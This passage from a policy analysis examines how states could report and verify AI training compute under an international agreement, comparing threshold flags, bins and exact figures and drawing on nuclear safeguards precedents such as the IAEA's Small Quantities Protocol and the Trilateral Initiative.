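| Sixteen bins | 1.8 times | 4 |
| One significant digit | 1.1 to 1.7 times | 5.0 |
| Two significant digits | 1.01 to 1.1 times | 8.2 |

Rounding to significant digits protects some states more than others. If a state reports 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, its actual total is within about 5% of that figure, but if it reports 9.8 × 10^25, its total is within about 0.5%. Logarithmic bins avoid this because the ratio between the highest and lowest amounts is the same in every bin.

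The bins need not all be the same width. Negotiators might want an extra edge at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, to see which states are getting close to a limit of 10^26. That would raise the average disclosure only from 2 to 2.2 bits, but the whole increase would fall on states with runs between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and mostly on those in the upper part of that range. A report of the example run would reveal 3.7 bits instead of 2, and the rival would know the run's size to within a factor of two. A state that expects to operate near the limit therefore has reason to oppose the extra edge.

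Wide bins protect a state only if its rivals' own estimates are less precise than the bins. A bin spanning a factor of ten, as two of the ranges for Schedule 3 chemical sites each do, would hide a good deal from a rival that knew only that a run used between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP. If the rival could already estimate the figure to within a factor of two in either direction, the same bin would add only about 0.4 bits of information on average, because the rival could often have worked out the bin itself.

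### Why bits do not measure sensitivity

A state could disclose the leading digits of the example run, 6.9, and keep the power of ten secret. The rival would gain 6.2 bits of information, far more than from a flag, but it would not know whether the run was 6.9 × 10^23 or 6.9 × 10^26 FLOP. It would still put the chance that the run had crossed the threshold at 1/4.

Computer scientists deal with this problem by specifying what the adversary wants to do with the secret. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) describes a gain function, which assigns a benefit to each possible action by the adversary for each possible value of the secret. *Generalised Entropies and Metric-Invariant Optimal Countermeasures for Information Leakage under Symmetric Constraints* (2018) interprets such gains as the relative importance of having a secret revealed. Gains can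 also be all-or-nothing, as in the "binary" functions of *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016), which can reward an adversary for guessing part of a secret.

The next table applies two all-or-nothing gains to the same rival. In the first case, the rival wants to know only whether the run crossed 10^26 FLOP, perhaps because it would start an emergency programme if so. In the second, it wants to guess the amount to within 10%, perhaps to copy the run or plan a larger one.

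| Report | Average bits | Chance of judging the crossing correctly | Chance of guessing the amount to within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 75% | 2% |
| Flag at 10^26 | 0.8 | 100% | 4% |
| Four decade-wide bins | 2 | 100% | 9% |
| Leading digits without the power of ten | 6.2 | 75% | 25% |
| Two-digit figure | 8.2 | 100% | 100% |

A rival that only wants to know whether a state has crossed the threshold can learn this from the flag, and has no use for the other 7.4 bits of information in the exact figure. A state that wants to hide the crossing therefore gains no protection by reporting a flag instead of an exact figure.

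States might well want to hide their large training runs. In *Proving the Negative*, the August article in War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) thinks the United States and China might both agree to warn each other before large training runs if neither expected a small lead to last. But if a large enough lead brought a lasting and decisive advantage, warning would weaken that advantage. The leading country would then have little reason to take part, although the one behind might welcome the arrangement.

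Reporting a "below" flag can also be awkward for a state. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that verification might expose a state that is bluffing about its power. A government that has told its public and its allies that it is at the frontier of AI would not want to report every quarter that it has yet to reach 10^26 FLOP.

The 2026 paper *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* is about checking claims on confidential data. Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof reveals the claim it proves, so a state that reports a threshold flag can use cryptography to hide the number behind it, but a rival still learns whether the state crossed the threshold.

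### What a series of reports reveals

Under a compute agreement, states would report repeatedly, and a rival can read the reports together. Suppose a state reports every quarter for two years whether its largest run so far has exceeded 10^26 FLOP. After the first "yes", every later report is also "yes". The eight reports therefore have nine possible patterns, since the first "yes" can come in any of the eight quarters or not at all. If the nine are equally likely, the series reveals log2(9) ≈ 3.2 bits.

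That is less than eight times the 0.8 bits of a single flag, because most of the later reports only repeat what the rival already knows. But the rival can also learn when the state crossed, which no single flag shows. Seven of the nine patterns place the crossing in a particular quarter, and the other two show that it happened before the first report or has not happened yet. Twenty-four monthly reports would have 25 patterns, giving up to 4.6 bits, and could date the crossing to within a month. Two annual reports would have three patterns and give at most 1.6 bits.

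The date also helps indicate the amount, since a state that has just crossed the line can't be far above it. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that the computation used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year, or about 1.5-fold a quarter. If a state's largest run grew smoothly at this pace, its first "above" report would place that run between 10^26 and about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. For that quarter, the flag would be more precise than a range spanning a factor of ten. In practice, training runs grow in jumps, so the inference is probably safer for a country's total stock of chips than for its largest run.

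A series of binned reports can also reveal the growth rate. Suppose each bin spans a factor of ten, and a state's largest run moves up a bin in one quarterly report and into the next bin six reports later. The largest run took between five and seven quarters to grow tenfold, so a rival can infer that it grew by an average factor of between 3.7 and 6.3 a year. The state has then disclosed its growth rate, which is part of its posture, without giving a figure.

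If each flag covers only the largest run of that quarter, a state can report "below" again after reporting "above". Eight reports then have 256 possible patterns and could reveal up to 8 bits, about as much as one two-digit figure. Reporting "above" every third quarter would suggest to a rival that the state trains a very large model about every nine months. Daley warns that a sequence of aggregate attestations may similarly reveal how often a laboratory runs its experiments.

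The timing of a report also affects how much it reveals. A duty to notify within two weeks of crossing a threshold, like the one in the EU AI Act, dates the event about six times more precisely than a quarterly report does, and so reveals another 2.7 bits. A report due before a run starts, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, reveals the state's plans. Fixed filing dates reveal less, as long as every state files on them whether or not anything has happened.

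Separate flags for each run also disclose the number of runs, so a state that files 30 forms marked "below" reveals that it carried out 30 runs. If its rival had thought any number from 1 to 32 equally likely, the count alone would provide 5 bits of information, over six times the average for a single flag. A single statement that every run in the quarter was below the threshold would support the same limit without revealing the count.

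Designers of verification systems for commercial AI services have faced the same problem. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes how customers can check the output of a model they use over the internet, and it lists what the system may reveal. The list excludes any global count of requests and any serial number that rises with each one, since customers could use either to work out how busy the service was. The system also puts every proof in a container of the same size. A treaty could easily take the same precautions by using unnumbered forms of a standard length.

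### What rivals can already estimate

Some of the information in a report may be available elsewhere. Harack and colleagues explain that the conflict between transparency and security depends on how sensitive the information is, how narrowly the verification method targets it, and what the other side can find out on its own. If the other side's intelligence services already know everything that an inspection might expose by accident, the state loses no secrecy by allowing the inspection.

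Outsiders know a good deal about large sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its researchers find data centres through news reports and satellite images, study permits and company disclosures, and then use models to estimate each site's power and computing capacity. For example, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts as of September 2026, and projects 904,000 H100-equivalents there by the third quarter of 2028. Private firms do similar work. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells companies its own satellite-based model of data centres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

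The accuracy of these estimates is less clear. Epoch AI claims in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that it can estimate capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins". But according to TechSpot, Epoch AI's researchers caution that estimates based on cooling equipment can vary by up to a factor of two, depending on fan speed.

How much a rival learns from a cluster report depends heavily on accuracy. The table shows how many bits of information a rival would gain, on average, about the example site of 20,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the range it considered likely beforehand. The flag threshold is 10,000 H100-equivalents.

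| Rival's range before the report | Flag | Decade-wide bin | Two-digit figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1,000,000 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 7.8 |
| 10,000 to 40,000 | 0 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 18,000 to 22,000 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |

A rival that can estimate the chip count to within a factor of two already knows what the flag and the bin would contain. If its estimate is good to 10%, even the two-digit figure corrects it by only one or two thousand chips, and it is hard to see what the rival could do with that.

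A threshold flag can also reveal little about a national total. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the chip company Broadcom had shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter alone, so a flag showing that the United States has more than a million H100-equivalents would reveal little new.

Public coverage of data centres is uneven, however. The 99 that Epoch AI tracks are mostly in the United States, and according to Koopmanschap and Barten, the group has located only about 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. The public would therefore learn less from an American report of exact cluster sizes than from an equally exact Chinese one. China could reasonably regard identical reporting duties as unequal, although American intelligence agencies may know much more about Chinese sites than Epoch AI does.

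Training runs are harder to estimate from outside than buildings. Epoch AI's *Estimation* says that training compute is often not reported clearly and is hard to work out. A rival can therefore learn a lot even from a flag by combining it with what the rival knows about the hardware. Suppose satellite images show that the example site has between 10,000 and 40,000 H100-equivalents, and power data show that it was busy for 100 days. At 40% utilisation, the run used between 3.5 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

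With the images, the flag "below 10^26" leaves the rival with a range that spans a factor of less than three. If the flag had been "above", the rival would have known the size of the run to within a factor of 1.4. Without the images, the same "below" flag would have left a range of 10^23 to 10^26, which spans a factor of a thousand.

An exact figure for a run's compute can also reveal utilisation, the share of the chips' peak output that the run achieved. If the rival knows that the site has 20,000 H100-equivalents and ran for 100 days, it can divide the reported FLOP by the most the chips could have done in that time. With the two-digit figure, it gets 40%, accurate to within half a percentage point. With the bin, it learns only that utilisation was between 6% and 58%, and with the flag, only that it was below 58%. Utilisation partly reflects engineering skill, so a company may want to protect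 it even where its chip count is common knowledge. Good outside estimates of a cluster therefore let a rival learn more from a reported run figure, although they leave it less to learn from a reported cluster figure.

### How sensitive are compute figures?

Arms control has always involved this difficulty. In their 2020 study of why arms control is so rare, Coe and Vaynman identify monitoring as the main impediment, because it has to be thorough enough to show compliance without threatening the security of the state that accepts it. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) gives the example of a ban on deploying a weapon at military bases. Verifying the ban would require a state to reveal where its bases are, and the other side could then target them in a war.

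Daley expects the same of compute. He argues that a rival could combine even a narrow compliance report with data on power consumption, satellite images, hiring, publications and supply chains to learn about a state's development schedules or its ability to mobilise computing power in a crisis. Records of chip availability and outages could show how reliable the state's computing base is. A state must also consider what its rival might infer from the stored reports years later, using better AI systems.

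Two recommendations published that same month seem at first to contradict him. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, called on AI companies to publish much more about their research, and judged commercial and geopolitical concerns about the sensitivity of such information "manageable". A shorter version of the report, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* by Fist, Khan and colleagues, repeats the judgment.

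The Institute and Daley are mostly talking about different information. The geopolitical part of the Institute's argument concerns industry-level technical metrics, such as how capabilities improve as developers use more resources. Most leading companies in the United States and China probably understand these already, so publishing them is unlikely to change the balance between the two countries. Daley is concerned with facts about a particular state at a particular time, such as when China will start its next large run, which a rival can't work out from the general relationship between computation and capability.

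The two come closer on the Institute's list of company metrics, which includes how each company divides its computing power between the stages of training, other research and commercial use. The Institute argues that the public interest in how far companies have automated AI research outweighs commercial sensitivity, but doesn't claim here that rivals already know the information. Daley's point about combining sources applies to percentages too, even though they contain no totals. If a company reported that it used 30% of its computing power for training, and outsiders estimated its stock at a million H100-equivalents, a rival could infer that about 300,000 were devoted to training.

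The Institute also leaves room for secrecy. It would make this publication voluntary, keep some cutting-edge breakthroughs out of it, and give some particularly sensitive information only to the US government. In the same report, it urges American intelligence agencies to collect more on Chinese AI companies, to warn of imminent risks, and to develop their own ways of monitoring compute. Since it wants these agencies to find out when a rival is approaching a dangerous stage, it presumably accepts that states have reason to hide the timing.

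Daley's case is stronger for reports under a compute agreement, because these would be dated, repeated and tied to a state, and the calculations above show how a few flags can reveal a schedule. But it remains largely untested. He cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but says it does not show what would happen in a whole monitoring system facing a hostile state. He wants technical bodies to test, before governments agree to a system, how much a rival could learn from repeated queries and combined data. He also concedes that no treaty can control what intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

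Delay would make some figures less sensitive. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold each year, a record run will be only 4% as large as the current largest by the time its figure is published two years later. A state might therefore agree to report exact amounts after a delay and threshold flags promptly. It could not delay the flags if the agreement was meant to warn a rival in time to respond. But for a state with a lead to protect, a prompt flag may be the most sensitive report.

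## How would an inspector check a flag, a bin and a number?

A threshold flag discloses less than an exact figure, but it gives an inspector less to compare with other evidence. If a state declares 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP, the inspector can check whether the site's chips, its power use and the finished model fit that amount. A declaration of "below 10^26 FLOP" fits many accounts of the same site, so the inspector may have to look much more closely inside the data centre before accepting it. An exact figure still needs verifying, because a state that wants to cheat can choose a false one that suits its hardware.

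### Compute accounting

An inspector can start with the hardware. A site's capacity over a period is the computation it would do at 100% utilisation. For the example site over 100 days:

20,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 8.64 × 10^6 s ≈ 1.73 × 10^26 FLOP

This capacity must equal everything the site did with it, plus whatever it left unused:

capacity = training + other work + idle capacity

Idle capacity includes the operations that chips could have performed while they were off, and those that busy chips fail to perform while waiting for data. The example site's chips were busy throughout and did only training, but they used 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP of the site's capacity and left 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP idle.

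*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of comparison compute accounting. It is meant to show that declared uses take up so much of the capacity that no large undeclared run could fit in the rest.

In the example, the capacity of 1.73 × 10^26 FLOP exceeds the limit of 10^26, so the flag "below" is true only if the run's utilisation stayed under 10^26 ÷ (1.73 × 10^26), or about 58%. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the usual utilisation in training language models at 20% to 60%. At this site, that gives 3.5 × 10^25 to 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, and only the top of that range exceeds the limit.

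A declared 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP commits the state to a utilisation of 40%, which an inspector can compare with power and usage records.

At a smaller site, the chip count may be enough. Even at 100% utilisation, a cluster of 5,000 H100-equivalents can perform only 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is below the limit. If an agreement required exact chip counts for clusters, inspectors could therefore accept flags for many runs without further checks. But several sites can train one model together, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect progress in distributed training to make this practical even for clusters of about 5,000 chips. An inspector would then have to add up the capacity of all the sites that could have worked together.

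### The nuclear precedent

The IAEA uses a similar account for plutonium and uranium. A plant's operator records how much material the plant held at the start of a period, how much came in and how much went out. The operator then measures how much is actually there. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For*, a glossary entry that follows the IAEA's definitions, gives the unexplained difference as:

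material unaccounted for = (opening stock + increases − decreases) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships out 100 kg. Its books show 520 kg. If the operator finds 517 kg, then 3 kg are unaccounted for.

Whether 3 kg matters depends on the form of the material. If the plant holds it as separate items that inspectors can count, the difference should be zero, and anything else points to a problem such as an accounting mistake. If the plant processes it in bulk, for example as a powder or liquid, inspectors expect some difference because no measurement is exact. They combine the errors in the four quantities to calculate how large a difference could arise by chance. If each quantity has a standard error of 1 kg and the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of 2 kg. A plant with no material missing would then show a shortfall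 of 3 kg or more about 7% of the time. A shortfall of 8 kg, roughly enough for a bomb, would be four standard errors, and measurement error would almost certainly not explain it.

The same percentage precision is much less reassuring at a large plant. If a plant handled 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1%, the standard error would be 80 kg, enough plutonium for ten bombs.

A compute agreement would need both kinds of account. Chips are items, so a count should match the register exactly. Computation is more like bulk material, because inspectors can only estimate it. If they could estimate the example site's computation to within 10%, the standard error would be about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is small compared with a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but about seven times the 10^24 limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Under the lower limit, a site doing this much permitted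 work, such as answering users' queries, could hide several forbidden runs within the measurement error.

Computation is also harder to check afterwards. Plutonium stays in the plant, so an inspector who doubts a measurement can repeat it. Once a training run is over, only traces remain, such as the finished model, the logs and the electricity records. An inspector checking last year's run must rely on the state's records unless instruments were in place during the run.

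### Measuring what the chips did

Baker and colleagues find no simple way to deduce how fast an AI chip is computing, even with instruments in place. Utilisation can range from under 1% to around 90%, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the programming. An inspector could measure power use, but chips also spend power on moving data, and their power use rises faster than their speed as engineers increase the clock rate. Temperature also affects their speed. When Meta trained Llama 3, the chips' output varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day.

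Chips also repeat some operations during training, because recomputing an intermediate result can be quicker than fetching it from memory. The example site might have performed 8.6 × 10^25 operations, of which 6.9 × 10^25 were unique. An inspector's instruments would register the higher figure, but the state could honestly declare the lower one if the agreement excluded repetitions from the count.

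Baker and colleagues describe three ways to draw up the account despite these problems. One is to count the hours that chips were active and assume that the declared work ran efficiently. The example site has 48 million chip-hours in 100 days. If inspectors think the best achievable utilisation is 50%, the declared run should have taken 38.4 million chip-hours. The remaining 9.6 million could have produced another 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, bringing the total to 8.6 × 10^25. That is still below the limit, so the flag passes the check.

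The method is hard on honest states, though. In this case, a fifth of the site's chip-hours are unexplained only because its engineers were less efficient than the inspectors assumed. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help a state reach the assumed efficiency. They acknowledge that this would transfer technology to that state, which a rival may not want.

Inspectors could instead estimate the number of operations from power use and other measurements, and agree on how many repetitions a state may claim. The example state would need an allowance of 25%. A larger allowance would make it easier to pass off a hidden run as repetition, while banning repetitions would make training considerably less efficient.

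Inspectors could instead compare the site's pattern of power use and data traffic over time with the pattern they expect from the declared work. This avoids converting power into FLOP. But Baker and colleagues warn that a state might find a way to do the declared work in fewer chip-hours while preserving the expected pattern, then use the chip-hours saved for something else.

Inspectors need the declared amount of computation to use the methods based on efficiency or on counting operations, and they need the details of the work to match patterns. An inspector with only a flag can't use any of these methods without learning more. The inspector would have to ask for the figure or work it out from the model and the code, unless cryptographic methods let the state prove the flag is correct without disclosing the figure. A state that chooses flags to protect its secrets may therefore face demands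 for more intrusive access later, when inspectors want to confirm the flags.

### Why a stated number is not a verified one

Suppose the example site ran at 60% utilisation and broke the limit by reaching 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. The state still declares 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP, but reports the chip count and duration truthfully. The false figure is consistent with both, so an inspector with no other evidence would have no reason to doubt it.

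Erben and colleagues recommend asking for two estimates of the compute used in each run and comparing them. One is based on the hardware, as described above. The other multiplies the model's active parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six, because processing a token takes about two operations per parameter and learning from it takes about four more. By this formula, training a model with 500 billion active parameters on 23 trillion tokens would take 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

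The comparison is less precise when some inputs are guesses. Honest estimates can then differ by up to a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues would treat a gap as implausible only above a factor of ten. The false declaration in the example is too low by a factor of 1.5, so the comparison would probably miss it. A developer could also falsify both estimates, and Erben and colleagues concede that comparing them would not detect fraudulent reporting.

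They therefore suggest getting evidence from other sources. Inspectors could estimate chip use from energy records, or ask the cloud company that rented out the chips. Cloud companies already keep detailed usage data for billing, but the data gives only an upper bound on the size of a training run. It is also less useful if the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group. That problem is worse in an agreement between states, because one government may be able to instruct both companies.

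Inspectors could also test the finished model and infer from its performance how much computation it took to train. Erben and colleagues propose this for spot checks on models declared to be well below a threshold. Such a test might expose a run ten times larger than declared. But better algorithms also improve performance, so it would hardly distinguish 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP from 6.9 × 10^25.

A stronger check is to repeat some of the work. In the scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe, a data centre records what its chips have done in enough detail for inspectors to rerun parts of it in a facility that both sides trust. For a training run, inspectors might take two saved versions of the model and the data used between them, and check whether repeating the training turns the earlier version into the later one. This is much harder to fake than a figure on a form, but it requires access to code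 and possibly to the model. Scher and Thiergart expect that in some circumstances a government would guard this information as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

The most convincing check on a number can therefore reveal far more than the number does. An exact figure is still useful because the inspectorate can first compare it with the hardware and power records, and ask for a re-run only if they don't match. Erben and colleagues consider hardware records generally less sensitive than the design of a model or the size of its training data. A state with well-kept hardware records might satisfy inspectors without showing them its code, but only if they trusted the instruments that produced the records.

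### Choosing which runs to inspect

An inspectorate could not examine every run this closely. Suppose states declare 200 runs in a year, all "below 10^26 FLOP", and two of these declarations are false. The inspectorate can examine 20 runs, and for now assume that an inspection always exposes a false declaration. With only the flags to go on, it has to choose at random. The chance that it misses both false declarations is:

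180/200 × 179/199 ≈ 81%

It therefore has a 19% chance of finding at least one.

With bins, the inspectorate can concentrate on runs close to the limit. Suppose one bin covers 5 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, and 25 of the 200 runs are in it, including both false ones. If the inspectorate chooses its 20 inspections from these 25, the chance that it misses both is:

5/25 × 4/24 ≈ 3%

The chance of finding at least one rises to 97%. If it had only flags, the inspectorate would have to examine about 163 of the 200 runs to reach the same chance.

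Real inspections are less reliable. If each one exposed a false declaration only half the time, the chance of detection would fall from 97% to 64% with bins, and from 19% to 10% with flags. Bins would also affect honest states, because an honestly declared run in the top bin would have an 80% chance of inspection, compared with 10% under random selection.

The 97% chance also depends on both cheats declaring the top bin, but a state willing to lie about the limit could also lie about the bin. If both cheats declared a lower bin and the inspectorate used all 20 inspections on the top one, it would catch neither, which is worse than choosing at random. If it used ten inspections on the 23 runs now in the top bin and ten on the other 177, it would have an 11% chance of catching at least one.

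However, a state that falsely reports a lower bin has to explain a larger discrepancy. It has to hide about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2% of the site's capacity, to pass off a run of 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP as just below the limit. It has to hide at least 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 31% of capacity, to pass the run off as below 5 × 10^25. At the speed the chips actually ran, 5 × 10^25 FLOP would take only 48 days, so the state would have to explain what 20,000 busy chips did for the other 52. It could claim that they were serving users, but it might then have to fake the users and the network traffic.

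Suppose the inspectorate kept to the divided plan and could also follow up anything suspicious without giving up any of its 20 inspections. It would then need only a 5% chance of spotting each false declaration from power and usage records to do about as well as with flags and random selection. With a 50% chance, it would catch at least one of the two cheats 78% of the time. The case for bins therefore depends largely on having independent records to compare them with. Without such records, a cheat could declare a lower bin at little risk, and the inspectorate might be better off inspecting at random.

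Exact figures let the inspectorate rank runs by how close they are to the limit, and they commit each state to a particular utilisation. But a state that cheats can choose a figure far enough below the limit to avoid attention and close enough to the truth to be plausible.

### Undeclared runs

None of these reports reveals a run the state has left out. Baker and colleagues distinguish undeclared runs on clusters that inspectors know about from those on clusters they don't, and point out that a cheat needs to defeat only the weakest part of a verification system. If a state can hide a cluster, checking its declared runs to two significant digits does little good.

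At a known site, inspectors can try to rule out a forbidden run through compute accounting. In Scher and Thiergart's version, the operator verifies enough of its chips' activity that the remaining chip-hours would not suffice for a violation. How much it must verify depends on the limit and on the highest utilisation inspectors consider possible. The table gives the results for the example site if it had spent its 48 million chip-hours on other work, assuming a hidden run would have to start and finish there within the 100 days.

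| Limit (FLOP) | Highest utilisation assumed | Chip-hours needed to reach the limit | Share of chip-hours the state must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 60% | 46.3 million | 4% |
| 10^26 | 90% | 30.9 million | 36% |
| 10^25 | 60% | 4.6 million | 90% |
| 10^24 | 60% | 0.5 million | 99% |

When the limit is close to the most computation the site could do, inspectors can confirm a "below" flag by examining a small part of the site's work, without learning the total. If the limit were only 10^24 FLOP, the state would have to account for almost all of the site's work, and the flag would let it keep very little private.

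Inspectors might avoid some of this by classifying the work from outside, using power meters and network sensors. Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would stop a determined state, which could accept 20% slower training to make it look like permitted work. They suggest giving inspectors temporary access to the code, so they can record what approved work looks like on the meters and then watch only the meters. They also suggest dividing the chips into groups of, say, 128, with only slow connections between groups. Each group could still answer text queries, but it could not exchange data fast enough to contribute efficiently to a large training run. Inspectors could check the connections with cameras and visits, without seeing any code. But the slow connections might also prevent permitted work with images or video.

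Hidden clusters are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding them is the first part of verification to fail as the limit falls, because smaller facilities are harder to tell from ordinary buildings and there are more buildings to check. Monitoring known chips becomes more expensive but does not lose effectiveness in the same way. If inspectors could track every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden clusters only once, when the agreement began. A reliable inventory at the start would therefore do more to rule out undeclared runs than precise figures for declared runs would.

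An inspector may also learn of a hidden run or a false figure from someone who works on the project. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects involve hundreds of employees, any of whom might report one. They propose that a state regularly send staff to a building that the inspectorate controls, so that an informant would not stand out. Such reports could help check flags, bins or exact figures, but they depend on how many people know the truth and how loyal those people are.

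Proposals differ on how soon verification could work. Harack and colleagues judge that states could verify rules on data-centre computation after about five years of serious effort, but not today. They propose installing purpose-built monitoring hardware in data centres and building a separate data centre, verified by both sides, to analyse sensitive data. They say that from outside, states can learn only the broad outline of a rival's activities, such as its investment in chips and power plants. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about an early agreement, though they also think most of the technical methods need years of research. Access explains much of the difference. Harack and colleagues look for methods that even military and intelligence agencies could accept, while Scher and Thiergart assume enough political will for inspectors to enter data centres and make up for missing technology.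 MIRI says that visits to count chips and set up cameras, which would confirm cluster reports but not run reports, could start almost immediately.

### The Small Quantities Protocol

Nuclear inspectors have already had trouble with states that were exempt from reporting because they claimed to be below a threshold. Non-nuclear-weapon states that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty agree to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. In 1974, the agency introduced the Small Quantities Protocol, which suspends many of the duties this involves for states with little or no material. According to the Arms Control Association, an American research group, a state qualified if it had no more than 1 kg of plutonium, or certain larger amounts of uranium, and kept none of it in a nuclear facility.

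The 1974 text of the small quantities protocol suspended all inspections and most reporting, including the initial report in which a state lists its nuclear material. A state that claimed to be below the threshold therefore did not have to provide the evidence needed to check that claim. *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols* (Mayhew and Pirnavskaia, 2022) explains that, as a result, the IAEA could not verify that a state qualified. In practice, the agency agreed to a protocol if it had no information suggesting that the state did not qualify.

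This mattered most for countries whose nuclear plans might grow. In 2005, before the text changed, the IAEA's Board of Governors let Saudi Arabia sign a protocol. Fox News' *IAEA Exempts Saudis From Nuke Inspections* reported that the Saudis had resisted Western pressure to accept some monitoring, and that the Board had no choice but to admit them. There was little concern that Saudi Arabia was trying to make nuclear weapons, but diplomats found its resistance disconcerting.

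The agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Board that year that it could either stop approving protocols and ask states to give up the ones they had, or change the text. The Board recognised that the old version was a weakness in the safeguards system, and on 20 September 2005 it decided to keep the protocol but change the text. According to the IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006), a state under the new text must submit an initial report on its nuclear material and allow inspections. A state can't have a protocol if it has a nuclear facility or has decided to build one.

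The Board also required states to give earlier notice of new facilities. The Arms Control Association reported at the time that, under the old text, a state had to tell the agency about a new facility only six months before bringing nuclear material into it. Now it must do so as soon as it decides to build. States below the threshold still have fewer duties than others and can combine some of their reports into one annual report.

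A compute agreement could repeat the 1974 mistake if it excused states below a reporting line from declaring their chips. Inspectors would then have only satellite images, trade data and intelligence to check that those states were below the line. A better arrangement, suggested by the 2005 revision, would let a state with no large runs skip the reports on individual runs but still require it to provide an initial inventory of chips, accept inspections and give notice when it decided to build a large cluster. Early notice should be feasible, since Erben and colleagues estimate that developers plan the infrastructure for a large run 3 to 12 months before training starts.

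Negotiators should include these duties from the start, because the IAEA has found them slow to restore. The Board could require the new text in new protocols, but each state with an old protocol had to agree to change it. Of the 96 states with protocols in operation in April 2022, Mayhew and Pirnavskaia counted 26 that still had the old text. Saudi Arabia announced in September 2023 that it would give up its protocol, and did so in 2024. At the end of 2024, 15 states still had the old text, and the IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about whether they are keeping their nuclear material in peaceful use. Cyprus, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia had changed theirs by mid-2025, which should leave 12.

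## Can a claim be checked without showing a rival the number?

An inspector usually needs an exact figure, or the records behind it, to confirm that a training run stayed below the limit, but the rival state needs to know only whether it did. A compute agreement could have states send their figures to an inspectorate that reports only its conclusion. The IAEA has kept states' nuclear figures confidential since the 1970s. Inspectors could also use a measuring device that displays only "pass" or "fail". Scientists have built a prototype for plutonium, though the governments behind the project never used it for inspections. A third option is to require a mathematical proof that the figure is below the limit, which would keep the figure itself secret, but nobody has yet produced such a proof for a large training run.

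### An inspectorate that keeps the figures

The IAEA's 1972 model safeguards agreement for states without nuclear weapons bars the agency from sharing what it learns with other governments or the public. It makes exceptions for staff who need the information for their work and, where necessary, for the 35-country Board of Governors. Other governments mostly see the agency's yearly conclusion on whether a state's declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use, which is in effect a flag, while the quantities behind it stay confidential.

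A compute agreement could use the same arrangement for a state's FLOP figures and its chip and power records. This needs no new technology, but it would place heavy demands on the inspectorate. Holding every member's figures in one place would make the inspectorate an attractive target for intelligence services. Inspectors from rival countries would also remember some of the figures when they eventually returned home.

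The rival can't check the verdict, so it has to trust that the inspectors had enough access, did their work well and resisted pressure from governments. Relying on trust becomes harder when the inspectorate accuses a state of breaking the limit. Other governments will want evidence before they act, and it will probably include the figures. Negotiators would have to agree in advance how much information to release after an accusation, and to whom. Otherwise a state could make accusations just to see its rival's figures.

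A Stanton Foundation memo on nuclear disarmament warns that every participant must be able to trust the information, which is difficult without a trusted third party. It also warns that one key state can cripple a centralised monitoring system by leaving it. An inspectorate for the United States and China would face both problems, and it would still hold years of a state's figures after that state left.

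### The Trilateral Initiative

In 1996, Russia's atomic energy minister, the US Energy Secretary and the head of the IAEA launched the Trilateral Initiative (Disarmament Diplomacy, *Progress Report on IAEA-US-Russia Trilateral Initiative*, 1997). According to the IAEA (2001), they wanted a new system for verifying nuclear material that the two countries had released from their weapons programmes.

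Some of this material was still in the form of warhead components, whose design is secret. An ordinary IAEA inspection would have shown inspectors the exact mass and composition of the plutonium. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others make weapons, and the IAEA's inspectors come from many countries. *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea, 2001) describes the technical task as finding measurements that would give inspectors no possible access to design secrets but still give the IAEA credible, independent assurance.

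The three parties agreed to check a few general properties, or attributes, of whatever was in a closed container. *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, lists them as the presence of plutonium, its isotopic composition and its mass. Isotopes are versions of an element with different atomic weights, and weapon-grade plutonium is at least 93% plutonium-239.

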